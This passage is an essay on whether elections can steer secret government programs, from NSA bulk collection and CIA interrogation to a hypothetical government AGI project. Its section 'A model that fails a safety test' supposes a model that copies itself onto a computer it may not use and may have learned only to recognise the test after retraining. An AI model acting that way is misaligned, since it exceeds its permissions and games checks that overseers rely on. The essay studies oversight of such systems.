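At first most Americans did not object. In a Pew poll that week, 56 percent called it acceptable for the NSA to track millions of phone records to investigate terrorism, and 41 percent called it unacceptable. Opinion depended heavily on who was president. When asked a similar question in January 2006, under Bush, 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats called NSA surveillance acceptable. In 2013, under Barack Obama, 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats did. By January 2014 opinion had turned, and Pew found that 53 percent disapproved of the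 government's collection of phone and internet data and 40 percent approved.

Even people who disapproved had trouble knowing whom to blame, because Bush had started the program, Obama had continued it, judges had approved it, and Congress had renewed the law behind it. Party also affects whom people hold responsible for keeping intelligence agencies within the law. In the Strauss Center's *ISP Releases Survey on Public Attitudes on US Intelligence for 2020*, 23 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats named the president, while 27 percent of Democrats and 11 percent of Republicans named Congress.

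The first national election after the leak was in November 2014. The exit poll asked voters which of four issues was most important, and surveillance was not one of them. Senator Mark Udall of Colorado, one of the program's leading critics, lost his seat by about two percentage points.

Udall's opposition to an unpopular program did not save him in a year when Democrats lost nine Senate seats. His defeat does not show that voters punished him for his criticism, because he campaigned mostly on abortion and contraception, and his Republican opponent, Cory Gardner, had voted in the House in 2013 to end the bulk collection. Coloradans who cared only about phone records had little reason to prefer either man. Measuring the issue's effect would require comparing many critics with similar legislators who defended the program, but it decided too few races for that comparison.

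The 2014 election also gave control of the Senate to Republicans, whose leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to keep the program. Congress still ended it seven months later, in the USA FREEDOM Act, but it is hard to credit the election for a reform that the new majority leader opposed.

Courts contributed more than voters did to ending the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized it. The judges did not order the NSA to stop, because Congress was already debating the law. C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* notes that the House passed the USA FREEDOM Act about a week later, 338 to 88. Obama could also have acted alone. In early 2014 he had said he wanted the government to stop holding the records, but his administration kept asking the secret court for permission to collect them. Hours before the law expired, a senator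 complained that the president "could stop it now", according to the Congressional Record.

After the Senate passed the bill, its sponsor Patrick Leahy said, "This is how democracy is supposed to work" (Congressional Record, 2015). Voters did contribute, since legislators could see the polls turning and knew they would have to defend their votes. But the program had run for almost twelve years and through three presidential elections before the leak, and it continued for more than two years afterwards. The law gave the NSA 180 days to end it. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court order to get those connected to a specific identifier, such as a phone number.

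### What an expiry date does

Section 215 would have been much harder to change if it had been permanent. Opponents of a permanent program need a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature to end it. When the law behind a program is due to expire, its supporters need the same votes and signature to keep it.

The law's approaching expiry changed how the Senate voted. In November 2014, with six months left, 58 senators voted to take up an earlier version of the USA FREEDOM Act, two short of the 60 required. On May 23, 2015, 57 voted to take up the new version, again too few, and a plan to extend the old law for two months got only 45 votes. On May 31, hours before the deadline, 77 senators voted to take up the bill. Many defenders of the program preferred a weaker law to none. Section 215 lapsed that night, and the Senate passed the bill 67 to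 32 on June 2.

An expiry date forces members to vote in public, so voters can look up who wanted to keep the program. But this does little good if voters do not know what the law permits. Section 215 had also come up for renewal in 2011. Wyden and Udall, who knew from the intelligence committee how the government was using it, warned that Americans would be stunned or alarmed to find out, but they could not say why. The Senate extended the law for four years by 72 votes to 23. The deadline led to changes in the program only after Snowden had told voters about it.

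Legislators also fear a deadline less once they have missed one. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that intelligence agencies reported no disruption from the brief lapse of Section 215 in 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the FISA Provisions*, Section 215 expired again on March 15, 2020, when Congress could not agree on further changes, but it still applied to investigations that had begun by then.

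Congress is now in a similar dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The provision lets agencies collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans, from American companies without a warrant for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* observes that Congress has generally changed the law when renewing it. In 2024, for example, Congress added the FBI's rules for searching the collected data for information about Americans to the law. The number of those searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though the FBI had begun tightening its procedures before the new law.

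Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had said beforehand that this would be the first lapse since 2008. Collection continues because the secret court had already approved it until March 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects the new majority to reform the law. But Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new members arrive. One plan is to put the renewal into the annual defense bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes the matter as unsettled in mid-November. If the plan succeeds, the outgoing Congress will decide,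 and members whom voters later question can say they were voting for the whole defense bill.

### CIA interrogation

The CIA began holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad in 2002. It deprived them of sleep, slammed them into walls and waterboarded three of them, pouring water over their faces to make them feel they were drowning. Newspapers published hints of harsh treatment that year. Many more people took an interest in April 2004, when photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a military prison in Iraq. Within weeks, reporters also revealed that the CIA had waterboarded a prisoner and that government lawyers had secretly approved the agency's methods.

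Bush faced the voters that November. In a Pew poll in July, 53 percent of Americans said torturing suspected terrorists to gain important information was rarely or never justified, and 43 percent said it was often or sometimes justified. Bush's opponent, John Kerry, did not make the subject a major part of his campaign. In the exit poll, 19 percent of voters called terrorism their most important issue, and 86 percent of them voted for Bush, who won by 2.4 percentage points. The disclosures may have cost him some votes, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the Iraq war.

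The program changed a lot before the next presidential election. In November 2005 the *Washington Post* revealed the secret prisons, and in December Congress banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of prisoners. In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that part of the Geneva Conventions protected al-Qaeda prisoners. That September Bush admitted the program existed and moved fourteen prisoners from CIA custody to Guantánamo Bay. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, the CIA last used its harsh methods in November 2007 and held no prisoners after April 2008.

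Voters had some influence through Congress. After the Democrats won both houses in 2006, they passed a bill limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Bush vetoed it in March 2008 and kept control of the program.

On January 22, 2009, two days after taking office, Obama ordered the CIA to close its prisons and limited all interrogators to the methods in the Army manual. This looks like the clearest case of an election changing a secret program, although the program probably carried little weight with voters. They knew about it and which president had started it, the winner had promised to end it, and the CIA obeyed him. But in the 2008 exit poll, 63 percent of voters named the economy as the most important issue and only 9 percent named terrorism.

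The candidates also differed less on interrogation than it seemed. Obama's opponent, John McCain, had been tortured as a prisoner of war in Vietnam and had led the fight for the 2005 ban. He would almost certainly not have brought back waterboarding. But he had opposed the bill that Bush vetoed, because he thought the CIA should be able to use some lawful methods not in the Army manual. The choice between them therefore affected which methods the CIA could use, and possibly whether it could hold prisoners at all.

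The 2004 election had not stopped the program, and the 2008 election had only a partial effect. Courts, reporters and Congress had already mostly stopped it by then, but the election led to a ban on the CIA restarting it. Voters brought this about more by choosing Obama than by asking for a ban, since most were thinking about the financial crisis. Obama imposed the ban by executive order, which a later president could have reversed, but in 2015 Congress wrote the Army manual limit into law. Donald Trump won the 2016 election after promising to bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". His victory was not enough to restart the program, because his defense secretary opposed it and the 2015 law barred it.

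Almost no one was punished for the CIA's torture of prisoners. Bush could not run again, and voters could not easily blame McCain, the Republican nominee in 2008, in his place. Obama said in April 2009 that the government would not prosecute CIA officers who had relied on legal advice in good faith. A federal prosecutor reviewed the treatment of 101 prisoners, investigated two deaths more fully, and closed the cases in 2012 without charges. Jay Bybee, who had signed the main legal opinion approving the interrogation methods, was by then a federal appeals judge. In 2018 the Senate confirmed Gina Haspel, who had run one of the secret prisons, as director of the CIA. A former CIA officer who had discussed waterboarding on television went to prison for giving a reporter the name of a covert colleague.

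| Program | Began | Exposed | Next national election | What changed | What mainly changed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total Information Awareness | 2002 | November 2002 | 2004 | Public program closed in 2003; parts continued in secret | Congress, under public criticism |
| NSA phone records | 2001 | June 2013 | 2014 | Bulk collection ended in 2015 | A leak, a court ruling and an expiry date |
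| CIA interrogation | 2002 | In stages from 2004 | 2004 | Mostly stopped by 2008; banned in 2009 | Reporters, courts and Congress, then a new president |

### Secrecy against success

Americans did not turn further against torture as they learned more about it. In April 2009, 49 percent told Pew it was often or sometimes justified, up from 43 percent in 2004. In December 2014, days after the Senate committee published its findings, 51 percent said the CIA's methods had been justified and 29 percent said they had not. The committee had concluded that the methods were not an effective way to get intelligence, but 56 percent of the public believed they had helped prevent attacks.

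People may care less about what a secret program does than about whether it works. Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, tested this with three survey experiments in November 2018, each on about 1,000 American adults. Participants read about two imaginary crises abroad, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. In each, the U.S. government helped rebels and either told the American public or kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated the government's actions from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval), then rated them again after being randomly assigned to read that the operation had succeeded or failed.

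Polls on real covert operations usually find low support, but people may oppose an operation because they expect it to fail or to use ugly methods. Myrick's experiments held everything else constant to measure how much people minded the secrecy itself. The second experiment told some participants that more than 80 percent of the public opposed interfering in the country. In the third, the government kept the operation secret even though military experts agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome.

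| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the result is known | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Basic version | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| 2. Some told that the public was opposed | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy gave no advantage | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

Success affected approval roughly 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy did. In the first experiment, the estimates imply an average rating on the seven-point scale of about 4.2 for a secret operation that succeeded and 3.2 for a public one that failed. Public opposition lowered approval by about 0.3 points but did not make people mind secrecy more.

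Asking twice may have drawn attention to the result, since it was the only new information before the second question. Myrick therefore repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people, who read everything together and answered once. Secrecy mattered even less in this version than in the original.

The experiments measured approval, not votes, and participants gave up nothing by objecting to secrecy, so the results would tend to overstate how much people care about it. But the operations were abroad, no Americans died in them, and none involved spying on Americans. People may be less forgiving of programs whose targets include them. The reason for secrecy may also matter. Myrick's *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (2023) found that people are less tolerant of secret talks when a government uses secrecy to avoid criticism at home.

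The researcher made up the information about success, so participants could also take it as given. In real cases it usually comes from the agency that ran the program. Two survey experiments in *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) suggest that officials can raise support for military force through selective, anonymous leaks, which lead people to assume that a policy is working. In January 2014 an independent federal privacy board reported that it could not find a single case in which the phone records program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The CIA's defenders, however, said that its interrogations had helped find Osama bin Laden, and most of the public seems to have believed them rather than the Senate.

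An official who expects voters to judge this way has good reason to hide a program she thinks will succeed, even if it may become public later. If it does, she also has a reason to exaggerate its results.

### The programs nobody can study

Researchers can study how voters react only to exposed programs, which are not a random sample. A program is more likely to come out if it fails visibly, involves many people, or disturbs an insider enough that they leak it. TIA, the phone records program and the secret prisons also went against principles that people could understand without technical training. An engineer's bad decision about a weapon's safety is less likely to reach a newspaper.

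Suppose a government runs 40 secret programs, and voters would object to 20 of them if they knew. Each objectionable program has a 30 percent chance of exposure, and each of the others has a 5 percent chance. On average, six objectionable programs and one of the others will be exposed. If public pressure changes three of those six, it has changed 15 percent of the objectionable programs. A historian might conclude that it works half the time, because the other 14 objectionable programs are still hidden.

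The error can also go in the opposite direction, because officials may drop plans for fear of exposure. Myrick cites research by Joseph and Poznansky which found that the United States avoids covert operations in countries where dense communications networks make exposure more likely. If officials had abandoned another ten objectionable programs before they began, public pressure would have stopped or changed 13 out of 30, or 43 percent, but the historian would still see the same seven exposed programs.

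Declassified files eventually fill some of the gaps, but officials can destroy the records that would embarrass them most. In November 2005, a week after the *Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons, the agency destroyed 92 videotapes of its interrogations. The public learned of the tapes two years later because reporters found out about them.

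## Whether elections could steer a government AGI project

The American government has no publicly known project to build AGI, so voters could influence one before it starts. They had no such chance with the atomic bomb or the collection of phone records. Voters would find it much harder to steer a project once it was running.

### What exists and what people have proposed

In its 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It also wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress has not created such a program.

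The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to use AI for scientific research, a different purpose from that of a government AGI project. Trump's order does describe "a race for global technology dominance" in AI, according to the text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. The Energy Department had to identify computers that could support the mission, including the national laboratories' supercomputers, and catalog suitable datasets within 120 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*.

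In October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy but does not develop AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members also include the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary as members. A few days before the announcement, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

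Other proposals would change who owns the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large ones. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg 2026) describes this idea as close to Sanders's reasoning. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) goes further and calls for the government to seize the companies without paying for them. Ackerman calls this a "sovereignty question" that the people must win.

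In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalization and partial public stakes. He expects that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches get support, and that this would harm competition and innovation. Most of his objections would apply even if voters had perfect control over those officials. But the case for public ownership depends on voters having at least some control, because without it public ownership only moves power from executives to officials. With a partial stake, voters would have a say only through whoever votes the government's shares.

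### The argument for democratic control

The argument that a government AGI project would be democratic has three premises: an elected government would run the project, voters can judge that government, and they can replace it in time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to take charge of AGI development, and he thought such power would be safer under a public chain of command with constitutional checks than in a private company.

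The same idea came up in a dispute over existing AI in early 2026. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a penalty normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. In March a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction.

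According to Tech Policy Press, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the government, not the vendor, should determine lawful military use. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, explicitly connected this position to voters. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that such decisions must stay "in the hands of the people", and that the alternative is rule by corporate executives. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, calls the Pentagon's principle entirely defensible, since Lockheed Martin does not tell the military which missions to fly.

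Emil Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and said no company should impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Lawfare. This is a good argument against letting a company decide, but it does less to show that voters decide, because Congress had passed very little. Military AI operates mostly under general Pentagon guidance about "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than legal limits (DefenseScoop, 2026). In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) agrees with the Pentagon that the military should control its own tools, but objects that a defense secretary and a chief executive were setting the rules by bargaining, "with no democratic input".

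The first premise is therefore true only in a sense too weak to support the argument. An elected president would be in charge, but most of the people making decisions would be appointees and contractors. The two news reports name six members of the Super Intelligence Force, and only Vance was elected.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected on different grounds. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said that AI can undermine democratic values in "a narrow set of cases" and that surveillance law does not account for what AI can do. A use of AI can be lawful because elected legislators approved it or because they did not foresee it when they wrote the law.

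Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, gives the main reason to doubt the second premise. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she describes AI in classified programs as one black box inside another. The outer box is secrecy, which keeps out the public and most of Congress. The inner box is the AI system, because even its developers often cannot explain how it reached a particular result. A leak or an order to declassify would remove the secrecy but would not explain the system's results. Officials with every clearance can therefore approve a system without really understanding it, and the committees, courts and government lawyers who check those officials are in a worse position to understand it.

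The second premise has to mean that voters can judge how the government runs the project. They can still judge the government as a whole by prices, wars and scandals, but a good economy doesn't show whether the project is run well.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because a new government would also need to be able to change the project it inherits. Successive British governments inherited nuclear programs and continued them.

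### A model that fails a safety test

Suppose a government AGI project has trained a model to find and repair weaknesses in military computer networks. In a test in March 2027, the model copies itself to a computer it has no permission to use. Engineers retrain it until it passes, but some suspect it has only learned to recognize the test. The project's director thinks China may be about to deploy something similar and wants to deploy the model.

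The first problem is that the test result is classified, so voters learn of it only if someone leaks it. Even then, the director can truthfully say that the model has since passed, and outsiders can't check whether the retraining worked. Experts inside the project may not be sure either. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, notes that testing AI systems involves many context-dependent judgment calls, so a failed test can show that a model is dangerous or that the test was badly designed.

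Voters would also find it hard to know whom to blame. The director approved the deployment, a contractor trained the model, and the president may have heard only that engineers had found and fixed a problem. A president who wants to deploy the model has good reason not to ask for details. Trump cannot run in 2028, so voters could punish only his party's nominee.

The condition of weight would hold only if people changed their vote over one test of one system. Many more would do so after an accident, but by then they would be learning about the decision too late to influence it.

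Voters who want a different AI policy may struggle to find a candidate who offers one. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Daniel Castro describes two possible coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to constrain AI companies and slow development, while more pragmatic members of both parties want to speed up adoption and keep the country's lead. Voters therefore can't tell much about what a candidate would do from the candidate's party. If half of each party's candidates wanted to slow AI down, and the parties chose their candidates independently, the two nominees would agree on the issue in half of all races. Voters might have more choice in the primaries, but few people vote in them.

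The next national election would be in November 2028, twenty months after the decision to deploy. A new president would take office two months later and could order the model's removal. By then the military might rely on the model to protect its networks, and the project might have used it to help build later models. Even if the order were easy to carry out, it could come too late to make much difference.

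Voters could probably not steer this decision, though they might punish someone if it went badly. An election could still affect the decision in advance if the director expected a leak and thought the president would blame her, but secrecy and how far off the election is both weaken that fear.

### A hundredfold between elections

The timing problem is worse for AI than for missiles because the technology changes so quickly. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, which tests AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

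Congressional elections are 24 months apart. If the length of the tasks AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it will double 6.7 times between elections, an increase of about a hundredfold. METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundred times that is 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

This is an extrapolation, and the trend could slow down or speed up, so the table includes a slower pace, the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated in early 2025. A model that can do tasks a hundred times as long is not a hundred times as dangerous, and tasks with checkable answers leave out much of what people do at work.

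| Period | Length in months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From a presidential election to the inauguration | 2.5 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Between congressional elections | 24 | 100 times | 11 times |
| From Snowden's leak to the end of bulk phone records collection | 30 | 320 times | 20 times |
| Between presidential elections | 48 | 10,000 times | 120 times |

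Even at the slower pace, the technology would change greatly between elections. Candidates would have trouble making useful promises about it, since a promise about the models of 2026 might mean little for those of 2028. Reforms prompted by a leak could also come too late. The phone records program changed little between the leak and the reform, so the delay did not make the reform obsolete, but an AI project could have replaced its models several times in the same period.

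If a project deploys a new model every four months, it makes six deployment decisions between congressional elections. Voters then cast one vote that covers all six decisions and everything else the government has done. The first decision may matter most if the first model helps design the rest.

Democracies already make many decisions, including decisions about war, too quickly to wait for an election. Officials make these decisions, and voters judge the officials later. This works much less well for rare, irreversible accidents like the one in the earlier weapons example.

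### What voters can already see

Ordinary people use AI models and read about them constantly, which gives voters a big advantage they lacked with earlier secret programs. More than a decade after the first atomic bomb, hardly anyone had seen a nuclear weapon. Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and an analogy that ignored this difference would underestimate voters.

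Polls also show that most Americans have concerns about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac finding that 91 percent wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

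These results are unusually lopsided, although "guardrails" could mean almost anything. The polls show that respondents want more caution, which is useful to a legislator voting on a general bill but doesn't help anyone judge whether the model that failed a test in March 2027 is safe after retraining.

The midterm elections of November 2026 show a similar limit. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. Sanders said AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But industry-funded campaign groups did poorly and those favoring AI safety did well. Transformer judged that strong legislation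 had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

The new Congress may restrain an AGI project before passing any law. The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. During the Cold War, presidents started fewer covert operations when Congress was paying attention to intelligence, and CIA director William Colby scaled back the plans for Angola because he feared that attention. A project director who expected a subpoena might treat a failed test more seriously. Such scrutiny is probably the best way for the 2026 election to influence decisions inside a secret project, but it depends on legislators knowing what to ask for.

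Voters had their clearest success with data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, and nearly all went against the industry. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

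These votes met nearly all the conditions for steering. People knew what they were voting on, the question was separate from issues such as the local economy or abortion that could have outweighed it, and many of the votes came before construction. But a local victory may only move a project somewhere else, as the protests against Sentinel did. Local restrictions also generally do not bind the federal government on its own land. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium.

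| Decision | What voters can see | How they could affect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where to build a data center | The site, and often the plans | Local ballot measures and council elections |
| Who pays for its electricity | Their own bills | State elections and utility regulators |
| How fast to develop AI overall | New models, spending and public warnings | Congress, if enough candidates take a position |
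| What to train a model to do | Very little | Only through rules made in advance |
| Whether to deploy a model that failed a test | Nothing without a leak | Punishment after an accident |

Broad public concern can also influence officials without an election. Lichtenberg describes Trump as under pressure from supporters who distrust AI companies when he raised the idea of government stakes. But such pressure controls policy only loosely, since people who thought AI was moving too fast heard a proposal for the government to profit from it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance, at the September event, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If he runs for president in 2028, voters will at least know that he held this view.

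### What classification would hide

Voters know as much as they do about AI partly because private companies develop it. These companies advertise their models and publish some of their test results, and employees who resign can say why. Ackerman mentions Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". An engineer who left a classified project could give the same general warning, but could go to prison for describing a failed test that prompted it.

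The argument over Claude's military use became public in a similar way. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That month Anthropic objected to the Pentagon's contract terms, and members of Congress later introduced bills on military AI. Anthropic acted as a fire alarm, in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, because it knew about the program, disagreed with the government and could withstand the consequences of complaining. A project staffed entirely by the government and loyal contractors might have nobody in that position.

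Government testing of advanced AI already involves some secrecy. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order from June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the agencies in charge are to develop a secret benchmark that the NSA will use to decide which models count as frontier models. The NSA will tell developers and researchers the results "as appropriate".

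One reason to keep such a benchmark secret is that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. Another is that a test of hacking skill might teach people how to hack. But if a government used a secret benchmark on its own project, voters could learn that a model had passed without knowing what the test contained. Prat's warning about publishing decisions while hiding their results would apply.

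A classified AGI project would still be visible. Its data centers would need enormous amounts of electricity and cooling, satellites could photograph them, and chip purchases would show up in companies' accounts. Any private models still available would also give voters a rough idea of what AI could do. The Manhattan Project was conspicuous too, but most of its workers and their neighbors did not know what it was for. People near an AGI project would probably guess its purpose, but that would not help them judge its test results.

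### How far voters can reach private labs

Ackerman writes that most people currently have "no visibility into the labs" and no way of knowing whether the labs' warnings are sincere. This is a fair objection to any comparison that treats private development as open. Companies keep their training methods secret from competitors and choose which test results to publish, and voters cannot remove their chief executives.

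Voters can remove a president, so a government AGI project is formally easier for them to influence than a company's. In practice, several indirect means of control work better on companies. State legislatures can regulate companies that operate in their states, but they generally cannot regulate a federal project. People harmed by a company can sue it and demand its documents. In a lawsuit against a secret program, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence that would endanger national security. Congress can also regulate a company without first asking it to reveal secrets to the executive branch.

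Neither arrangement works well if Congress does nothing. Rozenshtein points out that one company's refusal cannot constrain the government, because it will get what it wants from another supplier, as the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI illustrates. Only legislation can outlast both the supplier and the president, so voters need to influence Congress under either arrangement. A classified project would make it harder for Congress to learn what to legislate about.

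### Bringing voters' influence forward

If voters cannot react in time to decisions inside the project, their representatives could make more of those decisions in advance. O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban the government from using powerful AI in its most easily abused functions, such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, unless Congress has approved the particular system. The president would describe the system, report its test results, and specify who could use it and for what. Congress could negotiate changes and then vote on an ordinary bill to approve the system.

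A president would need Congress's approval to deploy the invented model for one of these purposes, whereas the default lets a president deploy it unless Congress agrees on a ban. Members who approved the deployment would do so in a recorded vote. O'Keefe compares the process to Senate confirmation, because a system that does the work of a whole department deserves at least as much scrutiny as the person who heads it.

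O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test systems without approval, since they need something specific to submit. That leaves an AGI project's riskiest work largely outside the approval rule. A model that helps build its successor may never leave the laboratory, and a model that defends military networks might not count as a protected use. For voters' representatives to have a say in those decisions, Congress would have to extend the rule to large training runs and to models used inside the project.

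O'Keefe also suggests expiry dates for risky approvals. Expiring statutes helped end the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress could time the expiry around elections. If an AGI project's authorization expired in the September before each election, members would vote on renewal just before facing voters, and challengers could promise to vote differently. If it expired the following March, the newly elected Congress would decide whether to renew it. The March date is more democratic in principle, but the outgoing Congress could renew the authorization early, as some senior Democrats reportedly want to do with Section 702.

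Two years is also a long time for a project that moves this fast. At METR's pace, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow roughly a hundredfold during a two-year authorization and threefold during a six-month one. But if votes are frequent, members may approve each renewal by habit or let the authorization lapse because of an unrelated quarrel. Congress could instead make an authorization expire when the project's models pass a set level of ability. It would then need someone outside the project to measure that ability.

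Published safety indicators could help voters judge a project without revealing a model's design. Suppose a project publishes how many of its models failed a safety test and how many of those it deployed anyway. Suppose also that a reckless project deploys 30 percent of the models that fail, a careful one deploys 5 percent, and a voter initially thinks the project is equally likely to be either. If ten models fail during a presidential term and the project deploys none of them, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it is reckless to less than 5 percent. If it deploys three, she should raise her estimate to 96 percent. In the earlier example of a rare accident, a term without an accident changed her estimate by about one percentage point.

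The indicator works because near misses are much more common than disasters. But officials could cheat by running easier or fewer tests. Less obviously, retraining could hide a failure, since the invented model would then count as having passed. Someone independent therefore has to choose the tests and see the results. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, recommends embedding independent reviewers with AI developers, and a government project could have them too. They would need protection from the officials whose work they reviewed, and the right to publish the totals.

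Briefing the opposition would help with a different condition. It would make a change of government more effective, but it would not give voters a better reason to choose one. Presidential nominees have received intelligence briefings since 1952, and the government could add a briefing on the AGI project. A challenger who knew about the failed test could prepare to act on her first day in office instead of spending months finding out what existed. But she could not tell voters what she had learned, just as Dulles's briefing in 1960 did nothing to inform the public about the missile gap. She might even say less than before, because a careful candidate would avoid criticisms that came too close to the secret.

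Congress would need more expertise for any of this. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on new technologies. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants to bring the office back. O'Keefe proposes a new research office with separate staffs for the majority and minority parties, some of them cleared to study classified systems. Separate staffs seem like a good idea, because the opposition would not have to rely on experts the president's allies had chosen. Voters could then see whether the two sides' experts disagreed, even if they could not find out why.

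*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, calls for a committee of both houses to address the danger of AI that automates AI research. A joint select committee is temporary, and its powers depend on the resolution that creates it. It could combine subjects now divided among the intelligence, defense, energy and commerce committees, so voters would know which members to hold responsible. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had such combined authority and used it to promote nuclear weapons, so the choice of members would matter as much as their access to information.

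Congress's record with temporary committees is mixed. In 2011 it created a Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction and guaranteed its proposals a vote without amendments. The committee had about three months and reached no agreement by its deadline. Agreement on AI could be easier because the issue does not divide the parties as neatly as taxes and spending do, but Castro's two coalitions would probably both want seats on an AI committee.

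Baird proposes a bipartisan commission that would include people from outside government, citing the commissions that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. A commission could publish recommendations for voters and candidates to debate. But it would have no power to stop a deployment, and its recommendations could take years to become law. The law requiring the government to publish the total intelligence budget came three years after the September 11 commission's report.

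### If the project weakens elections themselves

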